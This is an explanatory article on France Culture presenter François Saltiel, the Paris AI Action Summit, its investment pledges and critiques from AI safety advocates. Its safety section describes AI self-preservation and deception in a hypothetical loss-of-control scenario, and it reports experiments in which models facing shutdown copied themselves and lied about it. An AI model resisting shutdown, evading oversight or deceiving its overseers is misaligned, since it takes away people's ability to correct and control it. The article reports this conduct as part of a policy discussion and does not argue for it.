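# François Saltiel and Le Meilleur des mondes on the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

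## The programme, its presenter and the summit

*Le Meilleur des mondes* is a French radio programme about digital technology and its effects on society. The journalist François Saltiel launched it in September 2021 on France Culture, the national public radio station for culture and ideas. The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that the British government began in 2023 with a meeting on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The Paris hosts gave more attention to using AI and attracting investment.

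The summit fell well within Saltiel's field. However, France Culture's printed schedule for 2024–25, the season of the summit, does not include *Le Meilleur des mondes*. It lists Saltiel only for a short column in the breakfast programme.

### François Saltiel

Saltiel came to the programme from journalism and teaching. In its autumn press kit, France Culture (2021) introduced him as a producer and as a journalist on *28 minutes*, a current-affairs programme on the Franco-German channel Arte. He also taught at the IFP, the media and journalism institute of Panthéon-Assas University in Paris.

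By then he had published two books with Flammarion. *Le vendeur de thé qui changea le monde avec un hashtag* ("The tea seller who changed the world with a hashtag", 2018) is about hashtags that transform people's lives. *La société du sans-contact* ("The contactless society"), subtitled "selfie of a falling world", followed in September 2020. Both books came out before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, so the second book's gloomy subtitle is weak evidence of what Saltiel thinks about AI.

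French sources usually call Saltiel the *producteur* of his programmes. In French public radio, a *producteur* devises a programme, prepares it and normally presents it as well, so the word covers more than "producer" does in English. A *producteur* therefore has a good deal of influence over how a programme frames its subject, through the choice of question, guests, words and emphasis.

By autumn 2023 Saltiel also had a daily column, *Un monde connecté* ("A connected world"), in the breakfast programme *Les Matins*. According to France Culture (2023), he analysed one news story about digital technology in each edition. The column aired at 8:52, about three minutes before the next item.

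### The programme from 2021 to 2024

*Le Meilleur des mondes* began as an hour-long discussion programme on Fridays from 9 to 10 p.m. In its press kit, France Culture announced that Saltiel and three guests would meet each week to open the future to debate and question the new technologies reshaping society. Sandrine Treiner, then the station's director, described the programme more modestly in the kit as a weekly magazine on the uses of digital technology. Her description places it closer to social questions than to engineering.

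The programme shares its title with the French translation of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a novel about a stable and contented society that keeps its members in their place through biological engineering, conditioning and a pleasure drug. The French title means "the best of worlds" and echoes the philosopher Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who insists through every disaster that all is for the best. France Culture used this double meaning in its launch text, where it described the line between the promise of a better world, *un monde meilleur*, and Huxley's *Meilleur des mondes* as thin. The programme was to explore that line, from fiction to reality and from utopia to dystopia.

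In the station's description, then, the programme had no fixed position for or against new technology, but listeners could hear it differently. vmagnin (2023) recommended it on LinuxFr, a French site about free software, in a January 2023 post titled *Un podcast hebdomadaire sur notre dystopie quotidienne* ("A weekly podcast on our daily dystopia"), which quoted the station's description in full. The post also confirms that the Friday slot and the stated purpose were still the same in the second season.

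*Le Meilleur des mondes* kept the same slot in its third season. The 2023–24 schedule lists it on Fridays from nine to ten in the evening, with a repeat on Saturdays at ten.

### The season of the summit

A year later the programme was missing from the schedule. For 2024–25, France Culture (2024) moved its evening magazines on society to eight o'clock and gave the Friday slot to a new programme, *Douce France*, in which Nora Hamadi reported on life around the country. The station now broadcast a drama serial at nine on Fridays. The brochure lists Saltiel only for *Un monde connecté*, still at 8:52 from Monday to Friday.

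The brochure contains no announcement that *Le Meilleur des mondes* had ended, and its schedule, printed before the season, shows only what was planned. France Culture could have brought the programme back for a special edition or published something under its title online. Still, the schedule is the best evidence of what the station intended to broadcast regularly in February 2025, and it suggests the three-minute column rather than the hour-long discussion. A column of that length gives a presenter time to make one point about one event, with little room for a second opinion and none for three guests who disagree with each other.

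### From technology to media narratives

In autumn 2025, Saltiel returned to a weekly hour with a new programme on a different subject, *La Fabrique de l'information* ("The making of the news"), on Fridays from two to three in the afternoon (France Culture, 2025). It aimed to show how newsrooms and online creators make the news, and how disinformation works. Saltiel kept the morning column, now from Monday to Thursday, and joined a group of specialists in *Le Fil Culture G*, a daily audio and video format, where he covered digital technology.

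The podcast feed of *Le Meilleur des mondes* is still active under the old title, but its description has changed. Its entry in Pod Engine, a commercial podcast directory, gives the purpose as analysing the major media narratives and how opinion forms, and no longer mentions utopias and dystopias. Episodes from October 2026 cover disinformation in the Brazilian elections and who sets musical trends.

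France Culture probably kept the existing feed, with its subscribers, and used it for *La Fabrique de l'information*. The presenter, day of the week and themes all match. The station has also published the new programme under another existing title. In Pod Engine's entry for *Mécaniques du journalisme*, an older series about journalistic investigations, the May 2026 episodes carry the label *La Fabrique de l'information* and Saltiel's name. If France Culture did reuse the feed, the change came at the start of the 2025–26 season, more than six months after the summit.

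Anyone who looks the programme up today will find a description of a media programme that did not yet exist in February 2025, when the summit took place. That description is not evidence that Saltiel approached the summit as a study of how opinion forms.

Podcast directories are also a poor guide to what the station broadcast. Pod Engine lists 82 episodes between 2 September 2021 and 30 October 2026, far too few for a programme that ran weekly for three seasons and then, under a new name, for more than another season. One cause may be that, as vmagnin noted in 2023, listeners could stream every edition on the station's site but could download only those less than two months old. An episode's absence from such a directory therefore does not show that France Culture never broadcast it.

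### Presenter, guest and station

An edition of a discussion programme contains statements from several sources, and some are better evidence than others of what the presenter thinks.

A presenter's question shows what the presenter thought worth asking, but not what answer the presenter believes. Interviewers routinely raise objections they do not share, because a guest's reply to an objection is often more useful to listeners than prepared remarks. If Saltiel asked a minister whether Europe regulates AI too much, the question alone would not show that he opposes regulation. A series of questions leaning the same way would be better evidence, though more of his emphasis than of his beliefs.

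When an edition has three guests, they are likely to make most of the claims about the world. For a May 2026 programme on the Lebanese media, Saltiel invited a co-editor of the newspaper *L'Orient-Le Jour*, a Radio France correspondent and the director of a foundation that defends press freedom. Each has professional experience of the subject and a position within it. A guest's claim remains the guest's own, even if the presenter does not comment on it. The programme chooses its guests, however, and that choice is part of its framing.

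The published description, the short text that accompanies an episode on the station's site and on podcast platforms, can contain its own judgements. For an edition about American late-night television, also from May 2026, the description links the end of Stephen Colbert's *Late Show* to fears for free expression under "trumpist" power. The text is labelled "by François Saltiel", but this identifies whose programme it is, and the sentence could have been written by Saltiel, a colleague or a website editor. A description is good evidence of how France Culture presented an episode to the public, but weak evidence of Saltiel's opinion unless he repeats the point on air.

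Automatic transcripts may not mark who is speaking. Pod Engine prints an extract from the October 2026 edition on musical trends, in broken English, in which an unnamed speaker recalls an interview with Paul McCartney about the album *Ram*. The story could just as well come from a guest as from Saltiel, though a hasty reader would credit it to him because he is the only host named on the page. Pod Engine lists five recent guests on the same page, but also states there that the show does not typically have any.

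Statements in the morning column are easier to attribute. A columnist normally speaks alone and in his own name, so what Saltiel asserts there, apart from quotations, counts as his own statement.

### AI safety and loss of control

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm can come from misuse, such as using a system to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It can also come from accidents, as when a system people rely on fails in a way its makers did not foresee, or from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

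People could lose control of an AI system even if it had no feelings or ill will. Suppose a company gives a very capable system a goal and access to computers, money and other software to pursue it. If the goal differs even slightly from what the company intended, the company will want to correct it. But correcting the system or switching it off would keep it from reaching its current goal, so a system that plans well enough may find ways to prevent that, such as hiding what it does or copying itself elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. Those who take it seriously argue that precautions have to be in place beforehand, because people who have lost control of a system may not get a second chance.

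Other concerns about AI, such as discrimination, job losses, energy use and the power of a few large companies, usually go by different names, although the boundary is open to dispute. French adds further confusion because "AI safety" is usually translated as *sécurité de l'IA*, and *sécurité* is also the ordinary word for security, including the protection of computers against intruders. Only the context can show which meaning a French speaker intends.

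### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The first summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, had safety as its declared subject. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks. The meeting also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened.

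South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen AI companies voluntarily promised to publish rules for handling severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits set in advance. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to promote cooperation between their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models.

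President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in the city centre. It was much larger than the Bletchley summit. Its official closing text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), records participants from more than 100 countries, including heads of state, international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a page announcing the event, also lists artists and says Paris will become the world capital of AI for the occasion.

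The title of the Seoul meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, had already left out the word "safety". The French organisers put "action" in its place. The summit produced the Paris statement, a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The summit took place on a Monday and Tuesday, and France Culture's printed schedule listed Saltiel on the air at 8:52 both mornings.

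## The record of the programme's coverage and of Saltiel's views

No edition of *Le Meilleur des mondes* about the summit has been found, nor has any statement by Saltiel about the summit, so there is no basis for saying whether he gave most weight to safety, investment, digital sovereignty, work or the environment.

His morning column, *Un monde connecté*, is the most promising place to look. If France Culture kept to its printed schedule, Saltiel presented about sixty editions between January and March 2025, or some three hours of radio. The first edition that could have covered the final text of the Paris statement was on Wednesday 12 February, the morning after the summit closed.

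Guillaume Erner presented the breakfast programme *Les Matins*, which also had longer segments at 7:42 and 8:20. An interview about the summit in one of those segments would be evidence of Erner's approach to the subject, even if Saltiel's column followed a few minutes later.

The podcast feed is less promising. Pod Engine offers paying subscribers transcripts of 49 of the 82 episodes it lists as *Le Meilleur des mondes*. If the feed has carried *La Fabrique de l'information* in most weeks since September 2025, about fifty of the 82 are episodes of that programme. The other thirty or so could easily all date from the three seasons before the summit.

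### Other Radio France programmes

France Culture discussed advanced AI in the week before the summit, but there is no evidence that Saltiel was involved. SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre dated 4 February, gives the description of a programme on general AI and lists its guests. They were Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor of computer science at Sorbonne University; Giada Pistilli, a philosopher who worked on ethics at the AI company Hugging Face; and Axel Cypel, an engineer who writes about AI. SCAI does not name the programme or its presenter.

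The description opened with the coming summit and the race between large powers, including the 500 billion dollars that Donald Trump had announced for AI. It then raised two questions that bear directly on loss of control: whether AI that surpasses humans was scientifically plausible, and whether concerns about it were founded. The title, which SCAI translates as "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia", suggests a sceptical answer.

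The description also presented general AI as an "autonomous super-intelligence", but many researchers use "general AI" for a system that matches people at most mental tasks, and keep "superintelligence" for one that far exceeds them. A guest could reasonably think superintelligence is remote and still worry about less capable systems that act on their own, but a debate about whether superintelligence is plausible can easily overlook that view.

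France Inter, Radio France's general-interest station, planned a special day on AI for 10 February, the first day of the summit. Saltiel worked for a different public station. France Inter's press release, *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025) ("AI: we need to talk!"), presented AI as a source of both promise and difficulty in fields from medicine and ecology to journalism and ethics. It placed the summit in the context of the growing strength of American and Chinese companies and Europe's ambition to lead in responsible technology. It said the summit was meant to promote ethical AI that serves the public interest.

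### Saltiel outside the programme

A few months after the summit, Saltiel gave an interview to *Méta-Media*, a publication on the future of the media from the public television group France Télévisions. Méta-Media (2025) printed it in its June issue under the quotation *On a beau être connectés, nous ne sommes pas forcément en conversation* ("We may be connected, but we are not necessarily in conversation"). The remark is about how people relate to each other through technology, a subject also suggested by the title of his 2020 book, *La société du sans-contact*. It does not mention the summit or the dangers of advanced AI.

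Much of the issue was about truth and trust. The investigative journalist Fabrice Arfi argued in the headline of his interview that truth had become just another opinion. The photographer Niels Ackermann wanted the media to respond to the rise of AI by becoming "merchants" of truth. The issue also included an article on synthetic friendships. An interviewer working on such an issue would naturally ask Saltiel about conversation and the media, so the subjects he discussed there are a poor guide to what he thought most important about AI.

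The debates at IRCAM, a Paris institute for research in sound and music, came closer to the subject of AI safety. They took place on the evening of Saturday 24 May 2025, in connection with *Le Monde selon l'IA* ("The World According to AI"), an exhibition at the Jeu de Paume art centre. IRCAM (2025) credits Alexandre Gefen with conceiving and organising them, with the participation of Saltiel, Stéphan-Eloïse Gras and Laurence Devillers. About thirty experts and creators were due to take part, along with an AI that would appear "in person" through a system designed at the institute.

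IRCAM announced a wide range of questions, none of them about the summit:

- Who would ChatGPT vote for?
- What are the environmental and social costs and benefits of AI's rise?
- What dependencies are emerging, and what new forms of autonomy are possible?
- Should there be a moratorium on AI?

A moratorium is a temporary halt, presumably here to the development or use of some AI systems. IRCAM's question doesn't specify a reason for one. People who fear loss of control may want a moratorium so that safety research can catch up, while others may want one because of AI's energy use, its effect on artists' work or the speed at which companies are introducing it. The question about dependencies is just as broad and could refer to Europe's reliance on American companies or to individuals' reliance on chatbots.

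Saltiel helped organise a debate in which a halt to AI was one of the options, but this is not evidence that he favoured a halt or wrote the question. Four people are credited, and any of them could have chosen the topics.

AI came up again on Saltiel's next programme, *La Fabrique de l'information*, in an edition on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary broadcast on 16 January 2026. One of the guests was Jérôme Hergueux, a research fellow at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and the author of a book on Wikipedia. According to *Jérôme Hergueux on France Culture for Wikipedia’s 25th anniversary* (2026), a summary from the French economics research centre BETA, he described the encyclopedia as a digital commons that depends on volunteers working together without central control. He argued that the massive arrival of generative AI and the concentration of data in a few private companies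 threaten this open model. His concern was who controls knowledge, which is closer to digital sovereignty than to loss of control over AI systems. BETA reports Hergueux's remarks but not Saltiel's questions.

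## What the official documents show about safety, investment and French strategy

There is almost no record of Saltiel's coverage of the summit, but the organisers and the French government produced an agenda, a presidential speech, a signed statement and several progress reports on the promised investment. Safety remained on the Paris agenda as one theme among several, but the agenda no longer included the possibility of losing control of AI systems.

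### One theme in five

The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. Sessions ran in parallel, so a delegate could attend for two days without going to a discussion of safety. The agenda did not mention loss of control, which had been one of the main concerns at Bletchley Park.

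Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, defended its wider agenda before it opened. She has a doctorate in AI and once ran the international association of mobile phone operators. In her view, the Bletchley summit took place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was still new, and public discussion had since turned to effects people could already observe. Companies had also made plenty of voluntary safety commitments, and she thought it more useful to make these compatible with each other and with existing law than to collect new ones.

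Bouverot also wanted results for countries outside the small group that leads AI development. She planned a foundation to pay for public datasets, including in languages that AI systems handle badly. Governments would provide half its money, and industry and philanthropy the rest. She took her example from the database of protein structures that biologists had filled over decades and that Google DeepMind then used to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This part of her case does not depend on any view about loss of control, and a government could pay for both public datasets and safety research.

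Bouverot said of AI escaping human control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She was right if evidence means a real case in which people lost control of an AI system and suffered serious harm. But in December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had published experiments in which leading models faced shutdown in a fictional scenario. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes gave false answers when questioned about it. The scenarios were artificial and reveal little about how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use, but the results are still evidence of the risk. Bouverot wanted the summit to work from the scientific consensus, which was a good reason to discuss them there.

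Safety also came up in the preparations. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months. The group covered safety frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines. It aimed to map the field and find points of agreement, a more modest goal than limiting what companies may build.

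### Macron's speech of 10 February

Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors, company founders and ministers. The speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk" in French or English. Forms of "accelerate" appear more than ten times.

He spent most of the speech arguing for building data centres in France. The country had 35 sites available, he said, and nuclear power supplied more than three quarters of its electricity. France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so new data centres could run on power that French homes and companies did not need. He contrasted Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with a French "plug, baby, plug". He also promised to handle data centres like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline, simpler procedures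 and one person in charge.

Macron did say he wanted to protect copyright, human creativity and children from AI. He left "smart regulation" and the public interest to the next day's talks with heads of state and government. He was speaking to investors, so the words missing from his speech do not prove that he had lost interest in safety. However, when he discussed regulation, he promised that France and Europe would simplify it.

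### The Paris statement

The signatories agreed on six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI; innovation without excessive market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. There were fewer practical results. Nine countries (Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India, according to the Élysée) founded a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

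Safety has a short paragraph of its own. In the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories recognise that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They promise to continue work only on risks to information integrity and on transparency. They do not mention loss of control, severe harm or the testing of advanced models.

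The word "note" matters because the companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety rules by the Paris summit, and the statement does not check which of them did. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits, so it offers little on military AI.

In the French text "Trust and Safety" becomes *la confiance et la sécurité*, with the usual ambiguity of *sécurité*.

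The first published list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Others joined later. Climate Action, an organisation that reports on sustainability, counted 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, apparently for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, so the British objection was partly that it did too little about danger. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His speech suggests that the US government would have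 been even less happy with a statement that said more about safety.

### Who promised the €109 billion

Macron first gave the figure on 9 February, the day before the summit. Most of the money was for data centres built for AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The industry measures such centres by the electrical power they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The largest pledges came from abroad:

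| Investor | Amount | Purpose and timing |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, starting with the investment firm MGX | €30–50 billion | An AI campus of about one gigawatt |
| Brookfield, Canada | €20 billion | €15 billion of it for data centres, by 2030 |
| Fluidstack, United Kingdom | €10 billion | First phase of a one-gigawatt site, due to operate in 2026 |
| Amazon, United States | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure |

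The amounts and purposes for Brookfield and Amazon come from the business magazine Managers, and the starting date for Fluidstack comes from World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. Together the four pledges are worth between €66 billion and €86 billion, or 61 to 79 per cent of the €109 billion total. That total is approximate, because the Emirati pledge is a range €20 billion wide.

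The pledges also differed in how binding they were. Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, a type of agreement that records an intention but usually doesn't commit anyone to spend money. Macron told investors that the €109 billion would be "confirmed" for "the years to come", but gave no common deadline.

The government's strategy document of 6 February 2025, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), puts public funding for research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The private pledge was about 44 times as large. Official totals vary with what they include. A report on the investment plan France 2030 counts €3.3 billion for AI, spread over nearly 700 projects in fields from health to defence. At a parliamentary hearing in January 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's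 *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026), the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, said that the state had started the movement but could not finance everything.

However, the private investment also benefits from public support. The state investment bank Bpifrance is a partner in the Emirati campus. In *Follow the money*, an investigation of the data centre industry, Lahaye (2026) also points to a reduced electricity tax for operators since 2018 and an April 2026 law that lets large projects bypass some planning and environmental rules. None of this help is included in the €109 billion, but it makes the private investment cheaper.

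### The comparison with Stargate

Macron called the pledge the French equivalent of Stargate and said, "It's the same ratio." OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced Stargate, a data centre project costing up to $500 billion, in the United States a month earlier.

At the exchange rate of the time, about $1.03 to the euro, €109 billion was worth some $112 billion. Stargate was therefore about four and a half times as large (500 ÷ 112 ≈ 4.5). France had about 68.6 million inhabitants and the United States about 340 million, which gives:

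- France: $112 billion ÷ 68.6 million ≈ $1,630 per inhabitant
- United States: $500 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,470 per inhabitant

Macron's arithmetic is correct, and France comes out slightly ahead. Its lead is larger relative to the size of the two economies, because French output is only about a tenth of American output and a tenth of Stargate would be $50 billion.

His comparison is weak because the French figure adds up the announcements of many investors, while Stargate was a single project in a country where Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were all building their own data centres. A fair comparison would set the French total against all American investment in AI. The think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) looked at computing capacity instead, and proposed that France aim for at least a tenth of American capacity, or five to six gigawatts by 2028. It estimated that a more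 ambitious target for 2030 would cost €250–300 billion, more than twice the pledge. The French and Stargate figures were also both promises, and both relied partly on the same investor, MGX.

### What became of the pledge

Nearly two years later, most of the evidence of progress concerns land and grid connections. Le Hénanff told the January 2026 hearing that 75 per cent of the twelve main projects had already secured their sites. Two weeks later, her ministry's press release, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, 2026), reported only that more than 75 per cent of thirteen investors had secured a site or were in the process of doing so. The thirteen included some who had made their announcements at later events. Of the 28.6 gigawatts that developers were seeking, about a fifth (5.8 gigawatts) had both a site and a commitment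 to connect it to the grid.

Estimates in euros are higher, but they differ. Lahaye cites the newspaper *La Tribune* for nearly €90 billion secured ten months after the summit, while the Finance Ministry's figure was about €67 billion. The two figures may come from different dates or use different definitions of "secured", and neither measures money spent.

The clearest failure is Fluidstack. In March 2026, The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had given up its one-gigawatt site at Bosquel in northern France, where the first phase was due to open that year. It also left a second project linked to Mistral, the leading French AI company, after winning larger contracts in the United States. A joint venture between SoftBank and the French company Sesterce soon took over as the site's developer,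 according to Blackridge Research's *SoftBank Group and Sesterce Launch Joint Venture*. But SoftBank's money comes from a separate pledge it made in 2026, so it should not count towards the summit's €109 billion.

The Emirati campus, the largest item, was still a plan in 2026. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia want to build it at Fouju, a village of about 650 people south-east of Paris, and have raised its planned capacity to 1.4 gigawatts. *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report in Terra Daily, describes residents questioning the project in June, after the regional environmental authority had called its scale "extraordinary". By October, an opinion column in Atlantico, *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), was complaining that legal challenges were blocking the project. The column is hostile to the objectors, but Atlantico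 had no reason to exaggerate their success.

The American company CloudHQ did open a 120-megawatt data centre at Lisses in 2025, but work on a building of that size must have begun well before Macron's speech. It was the largest in France when it opened, yet it has less than a tenth of the capacity planned for Fouju, which gives some idea of how much construction the pledge would require.

Companies promised a further €93 billion in June 2026 at Choose France, the government's annual meeting for foreign investors. Nachez (2026) found in *Choose France 2026* that only €45 billion of this was firm, all of it from SoftBank. Chang (2026) reported in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* that officials and investors had warned that limits on the electricity grid and slow approvals could delay delivery. Macron had presented abundant electricity and quick procedures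 as France's main advantages.

### The pledge in French strategy

France launched its first AI strategy in 2018, long before the summit, after a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. A second phase began in 2022, and the strategy document of February 2025 opened a third.

The AI Commission, which Bouverot chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion, came between the second and the third. In March 2024 it gave Macron 25 recommendations, including a €10 billion investment fund, more computing power in France, training for the whole population and a world AI organisation to evaluate AI systems. The Commission wanted about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, twice as much each year as the state had spent on its AI strategy since 2018. The €109 billion looks partly like a substitute, with the government turning to private investors because it could not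 or would not find public money on that scale. In June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced €655 million in additional public funding, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026).

On 31 January 2025, the government announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, as the French counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. INESIA has no separate legal status. It coordinates the state cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The claim that France dropped safety altogether is therefore wrong, although the government publicised INESIA far less than the data centres.

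Since the summit, ministers have talked mostly about digital sovereignty. In January 2026, Le Hénanff listed the threats as cyberattacks, data capture, economic espionage and information manipulation. At another hearing in May, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), she welcomed the postponement of the European AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

Le Hénanff called the data centre projects a victory for sovereignty, yet Emirati, Canadian, American and Japanese companies are to pay for most of them, and Lahaye notes that Nvidia designs nearly 90 per cent of the graphics processors they use. Macron seems to have recognised this tension. In November 2026, he called for part of Europe's computing capacity to be reserved for European companies, according to *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026). His target was one gigawatt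 by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, so that Mistral could stay in the competition.

### From Paris to Delhi

India, the co-chair in Paris, hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Le Hénanff had told members of parliament that France was preparing for it as a continuation of the Paris meeting, and in most respects it was. The Indian organisers replaced "action" in the title with "impact" but kept the broad agenda. Of the seven working groups, one dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power.

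The organisers put more emphasis than the French had on what poorer countries could gain from AI, a subject that was already part of Bouverot's plans for public datasets. The closing declaration was again non-binding, but this time both the United States and the United Kingdom signed it.

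## What safety advocates and other critics said about the summit

Some safety advocates welcomed the American and British refusals to sign the Paris statement. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thought the statement was worse than none. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, urged governments not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Other critics were more concerned about foreign investors, jobs, energy use or the cost of regulation. There is no record of whether Saltiel's listeners heard from any of these critics.

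### The International AI Safety Report

Delegates could consult a long scientific summary of the dangers, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, and contains no policy recommendations.

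The experts considered some harms well established, including scams, sexual images made without consent and biased answers. Evidence was gradually emerging for others: AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, large-scale job losses, and loss of control.

They used the term "loss of control" only for cases where people would have no clear path to regaining it. They called this a hypothetical future scenario and found broad agreement that existing systems were not capable of it. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. Researchers had seen modest progress in abilities that such a system would probably need, including using computers without help, breaking into other systems and evading human oversight.

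Bengio and his colleagues said governments face an "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless or unnecessary measures if they act early, but if they wait for strong evidence and AI improves suddenly, it may be too late to prevent harm. One partial solution is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger which precaution, and some companies and governments had begun to do this.

The experts finished writing the report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning, including one that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished.

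The French government had supported the report. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, signed a foreword with her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, and they wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". The Paris statement, issued two weeks later, does not mention the report. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called France "dangerously wrong" to dismiss it. Given the foreword, it may be fairer to say that France neglected the report. Bengio did present it in Paris, at the École normale supérieure, on 6 February, four days before the leaders met, according to an AFP story in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun.

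### What the safety advocates wanted

Bengio said after the summit that leaders needed to take the major risks of AI much more seriously and had missed an opportunity to do so. He acknowledged useful discussions about health and the environment, but thought their promise depended on dealing with the risks of the most advanced models. He called for urgency rather than a particular rule. His own report's findings on hacking and fraud fit well with his statement that "science shows" major risks. On loss of control, the report shows serious disagreement among experts, which is a reason for attention but doesn't prove that the danger is near.

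In an interview before the summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called on governments to require statistical evidence or mathematical proof that AI systems will not cause mass harm (AFP, *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, 2025). He had explained why at a public breakfast in Paris the previous summer, recorded for the Future of Life Institute in Bello's *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024). Russell said the most dangerous system would combine long-term planning with direct access to the internet, bank accounts and email. He compared AI companies to someone who wants to build a nuclear power station by piling up enriched uranium, with no idea how to stop it exploding. He argued that the companies should stop until they know how to control what they are building.

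As Russell stressed, researchers don't understand how the leading models work internally, so nobody could have mathematically proved them safe in 2025. A strict version of his rule would therefore have halted the most advanced work. Russell would probably accept that, but few of the governments in Paris would have.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute, had more practical proposals. He and the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, signed the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which the institute published on 6 February after sending the organisers an interim version in November. They wanted:

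- a session in which independent experts would discuss how likely loss of control is and how to prevent it
- a live demonstration of a dangerous AI capability
- a joint test of an advanced model by the safety institutes of two countries
- international "red lines" on AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or help to develop weapons

Tegmark and Aguirre also praised the ambition of the five French themes and supported a foundation for AI in the public interest. They suggested two tracks for later summits, one on governing the most capable systems and one on wider public benefits. France could have accepted most of this without giving up its own programme.

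Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI and the economic changes it would bring. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* adds that he wanted governments to monitor AI's economic effects and make sure everyone shared in the benefits. His urgency came partly from his forecast, reported in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, that AI would reach human level by 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

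Amodei and Tegmark both thought Paris had neglected safety, but they disagreed about China. Tegmark's institute asked the hosts to give Chinese experts time in the ministerial session and told both Washington and Beijing that the dangers required cooperation. Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead, which gives their companies, including his own, a reason to keep developing AI quickly.

### Replies to the safety advocates

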